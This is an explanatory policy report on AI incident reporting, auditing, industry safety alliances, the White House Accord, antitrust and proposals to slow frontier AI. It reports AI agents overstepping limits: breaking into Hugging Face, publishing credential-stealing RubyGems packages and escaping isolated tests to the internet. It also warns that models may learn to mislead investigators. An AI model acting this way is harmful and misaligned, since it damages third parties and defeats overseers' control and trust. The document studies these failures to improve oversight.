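The EU rules worked better in this case but might not in the next. The code is voluntary, and a court could prefer the Act's narrower definition. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI's internal research model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting.

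In another incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a site that distributes software written in the Ruby language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office.

Even a mandatory report under California's SB 53 would have needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. Cal OES can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers with the same weakness.

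California may change this. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has called for a stronger law. LawAI suggests listing events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting past its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. Such a list would be much easier to apply than the present test of catastrophic risk.

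### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September Zaheed Kara proposed wider changes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance. It recommends that governments:

1. make developers report near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
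4. require more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must keep;
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The argument for reporting near misses is that the same failure can be harmless one day and serious the next. If a firewall had stopped OpenAI's agents just short of Hugging Face, the weaknesses inside OpenAI would have been the same, and a report could have helped other developers learn from them before anyone was hurt.

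Independent investigation matters because the developer holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from it. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study its agents, but the two groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to demand records and testimony, hire outside experts and publish what they find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed a separate investigation agency in 2024. Either would be an improvement, though Cal OES, a state emergency office, would need to find people who understand AI agents. The federal testing centre has such people but relies on developers' consent.

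Better attribution would help victims most directly. Hugging Face needed seven days to learn whose agents it had shut out. Suppose a small hosting company finds that an intruder used three internet addresses and one storage account. If developers had to keep a searchable record of the addresses and accounts their agents used, each developer could check its record for a match within hours. Labels that agents attach to their own traffic would be less reliable, because an agent that can fake its logs may also be able to remove a label. Neither records nor labels would help against a criminal running an open-weight model.

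### The Forum's case against broad reporting duties

On 12 May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, the Frontier Model Forum argued that reporting of near misses should be voluntary, so that minor reports would not hide serious ones. It also feared that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, and would share less with each other if sharing might create a duty to report. It wanted deadlines that left time for proper analysis, and governments that could act on the reports they received.

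Most of this is compatible with GovAI's brief. A developer can send a short notice within days and send its analysis later, as the EU code already allows. LawAI's list of observable events would meet much of the demand for precise definitions. A law could also state that warning a competitor is not an admission of fault and does not by itself create a duty to report.

The two organisations do conflict over near misses. The Forum's worry about volume is reasonable. If a developer's agents took unsanctioned actions as often as those in AISI's tests, in 10 of every 122 runs, and it had to report each affected run separately, then over 10,000 runs it would file

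10,000 × 10/122 ≈ 820 reports.

Most reports would probably concern minor events, but a government could require them only when an agent escapes from an isolated environment or enters someone else's system. That rule would have covered the agents that one OpenAI team saw reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. No outside company is known to have received a warning about those agents through a voluntary channel.

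A narrow duty of this kind therefore seems better than leaving all near misses to voluntary sharing. It would still depend on the developer noticing the problem, and a company could avoid reporting problems by not looking for them, so LawAI also wants to require reasonable detection procedures.

### Reports from the people who use the models

Every rule so far assumes that the developer can find out what its model did. This assumption fails for an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. New York's RAISE Act covers only developers of frontier models. In response, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argued in October that reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that put a model to use.

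They cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which freely available models powered a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. The worm changed its strategy as it moved between devices. A company that published one of those models would have no logs of such an attack, but the owners of the infected computers might notice it.

Matias and Zhang also object to using training compute to decide which models to cover. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited DeepSeek's models as an example of the problem with compute. The models fell below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

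Better reporting does not guarantee a correct explanation. Matias and Zhang warn that training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. Such evidence would be less reliable if models learned to write what investigators wanted to read. There is no reliable method yet for preventing this, and no agreed standard for what an incident report should contain.

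Requiring everyone who uses a model to report incidents would be excessive. A restaurant whose booking assistant confuses two dates should not have to tell the state, but a hospital whose agent changes patients' prescriptions without permission probably should. Criminals would not report themselves under any rule, so their victims and suppliers would have to report them.

### What cloud providers, hosting sites and victims can report

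SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules on general-purpose models place the duty to report on developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have this duty for their own models, but not when they only rent machines to another developer. Modal, whose customer's program the agents used as a base, had no duty under these laws to report the attack, and neither did JFrog or Hugging Face. Other laws may apply, for example if an intruder takes personal data.

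Victims can report incidents to California's Cal OES, which SB 53 directs to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the channel is only for critical safety incidents, and Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not one. A victim would also struggle to show that a model had deceived its developer, since the evidence would be inside the developer's systems.

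*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a broader model in which users, victims and others who know of an incident can all report it, whether it caused actual harm or was a near miss. An office that receives reports from several sources could notice a connection that no single company can see. For example, a hosting site might report an intruder's address and a cloud provider might report the same address in a complaint about one of its customers.

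Three things are missing from the present rules:

- **Notice to the victim.** The developer's report goes to a government office. These laws do not also require the developer to tell the organisation its agents broke into, which may be unaware of the attack.
- **Protection for suppliers.** SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report dangers. It gives no comparable protection to a cloud provider that passes on suspicions about a customer and may breach its contract by doing so.
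- **An answer.** Cal OES has no duty to tell someone who reports an attack whether a developer has reported the same one.

Notice to the victim should be the easiest requirement to add. The law could require a developer to send a short warning as soon as it has good reason to believe its agent entered another organisation's system. In the Australian Medicare case, such a rule might have shortened the 84-day delay between the agent's entry and the report to the government considerably.

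### Auditors in Illinois and California

Unlike an incident report, an audit can find weak controls before something goes wrong, if the auditor is competent and free to report them. In Illinois, SB 315 covers outside audits as well as the duty to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict what officials may pass on about models a developer uses only internally. Such a restriction could leave a worrying discovery with an Illinois agency that has little power to act on it.

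On 9 September, California approved two laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognise some auditors as "independent verification organizations", meaning they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. A company, university, non-profit or individual can apply. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements.

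Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system created by SB 813 voluntary, and the law prohibits using that system to make audits a condition of selling AI in California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies.

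SB 813 allows the audited company to pay for its own audit (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The price must be a reasonable market rate and cannot depend on the result. The state will consider whether an auditor manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the developer's control. It can suspend or remove an auditor for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity, among other failings.

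These rules prevent the crudest pressure, but a developer can still choose a more lenient auditor next time. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. A harsh first report could cost it $8 million in future fees, even if the developer pays the first bill in full. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or requiring multi-year contracts, but SB 813 does neither.

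The public may also learn little from the audits. A recognised auditor must report each year on its methods, governance and relevant funding, but SB 813 does not require it to publish its findings on each company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from Anthropic. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

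A more ambitious version of SB 813 from June would have set up a seven-member commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law leaves most of the work to an existing agency. The law's timetable is also slower than that of the White House Accord, whose signatories have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before California's requirements are due.

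Congress might override much of this state legislation. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would prevent states from setting their own rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The post objects that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving neither federal duties nor state rules in place. A clause making the ban depend on the federal duties would solve this.

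### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

National and state rules also leave open how one country learns from an incident in another. At an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

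The countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange this information securely. They would consider a wider system only after learning what worked. Wong wanted the pilot to include serious failures and near misses that governments and businesses encounter when they use AI, not just those that developers disclose. This would fill part of the gap that Matias and Zhang identified two weeks earlier.

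Wong compared his idea to aviation, where airlines report near misses and investigators study them so that others can avoid the same mistakes. The comparison is helpful, but aviation has advantages that AI lacks. Investigators can examine flight recorders, whereas AI developers largely decide which logs to keep. Aviation also protects people who report their mistakes. GovAI's proposals on data and safe harbours would bring AI closer to this system. A trial scheme that copied only aviation's reporting form would probably get fewer and less candid reports.

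The pilot would also start without the United States, where most frontier developers are based, unless the US government changed its position. Wong's proposal grew out of a 21 September declaration that called for control of frontier AI, including shared reporting of serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The Straits Times did not name any country that had agreed to join the pilot or give a starting date.

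The participants could still learn something without American cooperation. Australia's prime minister signed the September declaration, and his government could tell other countries that run health portals how the agent in the Medicare case got in and which records would have revealed it sooner, though only the developer could explain why the agent went there.

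## July to December 2026: new alliances, the White House Accord and competition law

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members build and share free tools for protecting software and AI agents. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it was already working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six American companies signed the White House Accord. Because these efforts bring competitors together, they raise issues of competition law as well as safety.

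### Why Nvidia started the Alliance

The Alliance grew out of an argument about open-weight models. Nvidia cited Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, as proof that defenders need both open and closed models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a wide ban on Chinese open models at the time, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. The Alliance wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

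More than 200 technology companies had already signed an open letter asking the White House to support open-source AI, and some of them later formed the Alliance. Tech.eu reported that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, later told an audience that the company was trying to "get in front of this conversation" about regulation. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because a bank that runs one on its own machines has to buy chips. The argument for such models is not purely commercial, though, because Hugging Face needed one in a real emergency.

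Some security specialists doubted the Alliance from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Gene Moody of the software company Action1 said that people can already run thousands of open models offline and strip out their safety controls. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told the magazine he thought many such initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments did. Moody is right about open models, but most of the Alliance's tools protect the systems that agents run in or attack, so a hospital can use them whether or not the attacker's model has safeguards.

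### The Alliance's tools

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software through which the model receives information and takes actions. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues for securing both, not just the model. For example, a company might tell an agent to tidy up its files, and the agent might try to delete a customer database. The safeguards would not depend on the model behaving well. A separate program would check the agent's permissions, and the database would reject the command. If that failed, recovery tools would cut the agent off and restore the data.

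Linuxiac's *NVIDIA and Linux Foundation Form Open Secure AI Alliance* describes what the founding members contributed.

| Contribution | Member | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NOOA | Nvidia | Makes an agent's actions easier to test and trace |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | HPE | Prove cryptographically which program or service is making a request |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights in a format that cannot run hidden code |
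| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Supplies digitally signed security fixes for open-source software |
| MDASH | Microsoft | Coordinates several AI agents that find and verify software flaws |

Nvidia introduced NOOA with the Alliance, but several of the other tools already existed. The Alliance has so far mostly collected its members' work in one place, which can still help a small company that would not have known where to look.

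The tools also have limits. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a fix since its maker signed it, but not that the fix was safe to begin with. Frank Dickson of the research company IDC said in IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity* that people sometimes contribute malicious code to open-source projects, and that volunteers have to catch it. A company can use SPIFFE to tell its own programs from an intruder's, but Hugging Face could not have used it to identify OpenAI's agents unless OpenAI had first given them identities that outsiders could check and the agents had presented them.

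### A proposed exchange for incident reports

In September the Alliance was asking for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), its most ambitious idea for cooperation between companies. SAFE would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, analyse them and promptly inform the affected parties. It would also recommend safeguards against repeated failures.

This would help with two problems. Frontier AI laws require developers to report some incidents to a government office but not to tell the victim, and the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only its own members.

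However, SAFE would work much better if the companies whose agents caused the incidents took part. Hugging Face belongs to the Alliance and could report an intruder's internet addresses and storage accounts, but OpenAI, which had the matching records in July, is not a member. Unless SAFE invites reports from non-members, it could collect good evidence from victims without learning whose agents attacked them.

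### Vetting, and the doubt that rivals will share

Engadget reported 27 founding members, while Linuxiac reported more than 40. By October, the Alliance's website listed more than 100 companies. The Linux Foundation took over the Alliance from Nvidia in early September, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. Vaughan-Nichols saw a problem with one company largely directing a security consortium. The Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September.

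The Linux Foundation vets new members, and Weatherford said in October that hundreds of companies were waiting. He explained that there were companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this". Vetting does little to keep the tools from criminals, because anyone can download open-source software. It matters far more for SAFE, where a dishonest member might learn of a flaw before anyone had fixed it.

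At an open-source conference in Prague, Weatherford was asked whether the Alliance was only symbolic and whether its members would really share information with rivals. He replied that its success depended on the people taking part, and pointed to the number of members. He conceded that some companies would always ask whether sharing was in their interest.

The number of members is weak evidence of sharing, since a company can join, use the free tools and contribute nothing. Companies also have more reason to share some things than others. Hugging Face benefits when other companies adopt its file format, and loses little by giving it away. A company that reports a break-in by its own agent risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others.

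Weatherford's answer about OpenAI was less convincing. When asked why it was not a member, he described the queue without saying whether OpenAI had applied. Google, Anthropic and Meta are not members either. Hostility to open models probably does not fully explain these absences, because OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google reportedly signed the open letter.

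Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, said at the launch that the major developers needed to take part. He also wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond its task. Of the major developers, at least Anthropic works with some Alliance members, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, through Project Glasswing.

### OpenAI's work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic

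In mid-September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Kitson, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that Lehane considered collective safety more important than getting an exemption from competition law first. Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

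It is hard to tell how much this added, because all three companies were already exchanging safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, and the new cooperation could involve joint research or only more frequent calls between security teams. Lehane's account shows that the companies were willing to be seen working together without special legal protection, but it does not show that they had made any model safer.

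### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document signed by executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies and White House officials agreed when to put these layers in place.

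| Layer | Its job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Check the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
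| Independent board committee | Oversee the others and make sure that problems are fixed | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, if possible |

The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done.

In June, a security control correctly raised an alert during a hacking test, but OpenAI's on-call staff wrongly let the test continue. This shows why several layers of oversight might help. A separate internal team might have overruled the staff if it had reviewed the alert within a few days. An auditor who visits twice a year or a board committee that meets every few months would have been too late to prevent the July break-in, though either could have noticed a pattern of ignored alerts.

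The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors will at first have no common standard to apply. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards take effect, so their first reviews can check whether the company has hired people and written rules, but can hardly check whether the rules work. Early deadlines are still useful because they make it harder for a company to put off the whole task.

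At the December meeting, the signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Without such standards, one auditor might pass a company for having a monitoring system, while another might release a test agent to see whether the system catches it, so their reports would not be comparable. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings on its jailbreak scale, and it would be sensible to test auditors the same way.

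### A promise without a penalty

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text leaves open the option of making the measures law later. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the result as a continuation of self-regulation.

A company that misses a deadline therefore faces criticism but no fine. Criticism may be enough to make it hire an auditor, since anyone can ask whether it has. Criticism is much less likely to make it follow an auditor's private advice to delay a profitable model, because the public may never hear of that advice. The December timetable included no promise to publish audit findings, as far as the White House's announcement shows. State audit laws do not fill this gap, since California's new law is voluntary too.

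The Accord is more specific than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which set no dates and did not mention board committees. But Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, have not signed the Accord, though they signed the 2023 commitments.

### Chips and cloud services

Nvidia signed the Accord, whose four layers apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia makes its own models, so it has to monitor those, though its duties may be light if they fall short of the frontier. None of the four layers involves checking who buys its chips, tracking where the chips go or refusing to supply a reckless developer. The rules on its chip sales come from export controls.

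The same applies to cloud services. Google signed the Accord and has to monitor its own models, but the layers do not require Google Cloud to investigate a customer who trains a dangerous model. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rents out computing power and does not have to investigate such customers either.

Anthropic has agreed to monitor its models in use, but it cannot read the prompts that businesses send to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic's auditor could confirm that the monitoring works on Anthropic's own service and still learn nothing about misuse on Bedrock. Amazon could give the auditor access, but it has not signed the Accord. To close this gap, the signatories could promise in their minimum standards to sell models only through cloud providers that let an auditor check their monitoring.

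### Who belongs to which group

The table combines the most recent membership information for each group. The Frontier Model Forum named six members on its website in 2025. The same six appear in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 and in the Forum director's testimony in June. The Alliance column is based on the launch announcements and Tech.eu's report in October. All six signatories of the Accord attended the December meeting, with SpaceX representing xAI.

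| Company | Position in the supply chain | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Developer, cloud provider, chip designer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider, developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Cloud provider, developer | Yes | Unclear | No |
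| SpaceX (xAI) | Developer, compute seller | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Chip designer, developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Cloud provider, developer | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Developer | No | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | Hosting site | No | Yes | No |
| Oracle | Cloud provider | No | Unclear | No |
| AMD | Chip designer | No | Unclear | No |

Published accounts of the Alliance, such as SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), name only some of its members, so Amazon, Oracle and AMD may have joined without being mentioned. The Forum could also have admitted new members late in the year, possibly including Nvidia and xAI. Both have agreed to coordinate their Accord work through the Forum, but neither was a member when its list was last confirmed.

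No company in the table belongs to all three groups. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in the July incident, still have no group in common.

A hypothetical incident shows how this could slow a warning. An Anthropic agent, running on Amazon's machines during a test, exploits a flaw in Nvidia's software and breaks into Hugging Face. Anthropic can tell Amazon under the Forum's agreement. It meets Nvidia through the Accord, but those meetings cover standards and best practices, and nobody has described them as a channel for urgent warnings. Nvidia could tell Hugging Face through the Alliance if SAFE were running. If Amazon notices the attack first, it can warn Anthropic, but the Forum agreement's permitted uses do not include passing a member's information to an outsider like Hugging Face.

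Anthropic can contact Hugging Face directly, just as OpenAI contacted JFrog about a software flaw. Membership matters more for knowing whom to call and trusting the answer than for permission to send a warning. The three groups could fix much of this with little effort by keeping a joint list of emergency contacts and agreeing that members may always warn a victim. They would not need to merge or share their more sensitive information.

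### A threat indicator and a release date

American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competition normally pushes rivals to cut prices, improve products and release them sooner, and customers lose those benefits if the rivals agree to stop. Courts therefore treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other cooperation.

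How much safety coordination limits competition depends largely on what the companies share or agree to do. If OpenAI learns that agents can escape from a test through a common software package, it can send the package's name to Google and Anthropic, and each company can fix the flaw and compete as before. If the three companies instead agree not to release any new agent until March, customers have to wait, and none of the three risks losing them to the others. Even if the companies have an excellent safety reason, their agreement has the same effect on customers as an ordinary agreement to limit output.

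Sharing information can reduce competition even without an agreement. A company that learns its rival's next model is four months away can safely take longer over its own. A legal analysis published by Mondaq in October listed model capabilities, training investment and technical standards among the subjects that carry more legal risk than threat reports.

| What rivals share or agree | Likely concern under competition law |
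|---|---|
| An attacker's internet address, or a jailbreak and its fix | Low, if the companies share nothing else |
| Test results showing that an unreleased model can help make a weapon | Higher, because the results may reveal what the product can do |
| Common minimum standards for safety controls | Depends on whether they shut out smaller competitors |
| A joint release date or a limit on training | High, even if the purpose is safety |

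In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted the sharing of technical information about cybersecurity threats, such as threat indicators, attack signatures and defensive measures, as opposed to prices, output, costs, customers or business plans. The first row of the table fits this description well. The statement does not settle the other rows, which had little to do with cybersecurity in 2014.

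### Officials who see no need for an exemption

In September, four current and former American competition officials who served under Presidents Biden and Trump spoke against a special exemption.

- **Andrew Ferguson**, chairman of the FTC, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading companies might use it to keep out competitors.
- **Lina Khan**, his predecessor, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products.
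- **Stanley Woodward**, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, a former head of the same division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law did not forbid legitimate safety cooperation anyway.

Kanter's view that companies can make safe products without coordinating is only partly right. OpenAI could have secured its own tests without help, but Hugging Face could not identify the intruder without OpenAI's records. His legal point is stronger for this kind of information sharing, since nobody is known to have faced a competition case for warning a rival about an attack by an AI model.

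The companies worry mainly about uncertainty, which is why the Forum's director had asked Congress for clearer guidance. A friendly statement from Ferguson or Woodward would not stop a state or a private company from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. For example, a start-up that could not meet an industry safety standard might sue the companies that wrote it.

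Different kinds of legal protection would deal with different amounts of this risk.

| Protection | Source | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Justice Department or FTC | State and private lawsuits, though courts may find the guidance persuasive |
| Review of a specific plan | Justice Department | The same lawsuits, and any change to the plan |
| Exemption | Congress | Lawsuits over conduct outside the exemption |

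An agency cannot create an exemption by itself. The FTC's January 2025 statement on workers who organise could only interpret an exemption that Congress had already passed. Updated guidance would probably be enough for threat reports, since the legal risk is already low. Companies that want to set common safety standards have more reason to ask the Justice Department to review their plan first, because the legal outcome depends on the plan's details. Calls for companies to slow development together raise harder legal questions, which guidance on threat reports would not answer.

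### Guidance and legislation by December

The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in September, and Mondaq still described it as a possibility in October. The Accord does not settle the matter, because neither a White House invitation nor a safety purpose by itself makes a meeting of competitors lawful. The signatories should therefore keep prices and release plans out of their meetings on standards.

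Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill that would give companies a limited exemption for sharing information about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reported in September that the proposal had been included in a defence bill, but thought AI legislation was unlikely to pass quickly. Lawmakers were still trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill in early December, so the exemption had probably not yet become law.

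A limited exemption of this kind would protect companies from private lawsuits when they exchange warnings, without letting them agree on release dates. But its three subjects leave out some of the warnings that matter most for AI safety. The exemption would probably cover a warning about a model that broke into another company's servers, because the break-in would be a cyberattack. It might not cover a warning that a model had deceived its testers without attacking anyone, even if the developer's rivals were about to train a similar model.

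## September to December 2026: proposals for a coordinated slowdown and what they would need from others

By September 2026 the heads of several American AI developers wanted to slow down together, but competition law makes it risky for developers to agree on how quickly to improve their models. Besides legal permission, each developer would need to know that its rivals were keeping their promises. Much of the evidence for that is in chips, data centres and electricity records that other companies and governments control.

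### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatures.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed to. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In passages reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

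Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. The made-up scores below show how well one developer does in each case.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
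| The developer slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The developer continues | 5 | 1 |

Continuing is better in both columns, so both developers continue and score 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Evidence from outside can change this. Suppose a developer that secretly continues has a probability *p* of being caught early, after which its rival also continues and both score 1. The cheat's average score is

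*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*,

which is below 3 if *p* is above 50 per cent. The checks therefore don't have to catch every violation. But if secretly continuing were worth 9 instead of 5, they would have to catch more than 75 per cent. The more a developer or country expects to gain from winning, the better the checks must be.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan on 12 September for slowing down. His reasons were recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast,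 and the July attack did very little financial damage.

Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now. His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
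2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have been there on 27 June, when on-call staff let a hacking test continue despite an alert. METR's investigators first visited a month later.

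Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, but it is weaker against Amodei's whole plan because he also wants governments to require embedded evaluators.

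### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, also supported the idea. But he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies.

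Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its own model.

In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws had already called on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

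President Trump rejected a slowdown within days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

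Despite Trump's answer, his administration has been willing to restrict particular models, which is easier than limiting the progress of a whole industry. In June it had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities.

### What had changed by the end of November

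On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a law on frontier AI should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and the general pace of progress.

Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would not make new frontier models generally available until it was better at detecting misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also does not let a model that advances the frontier work on future models for 14 days after training, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

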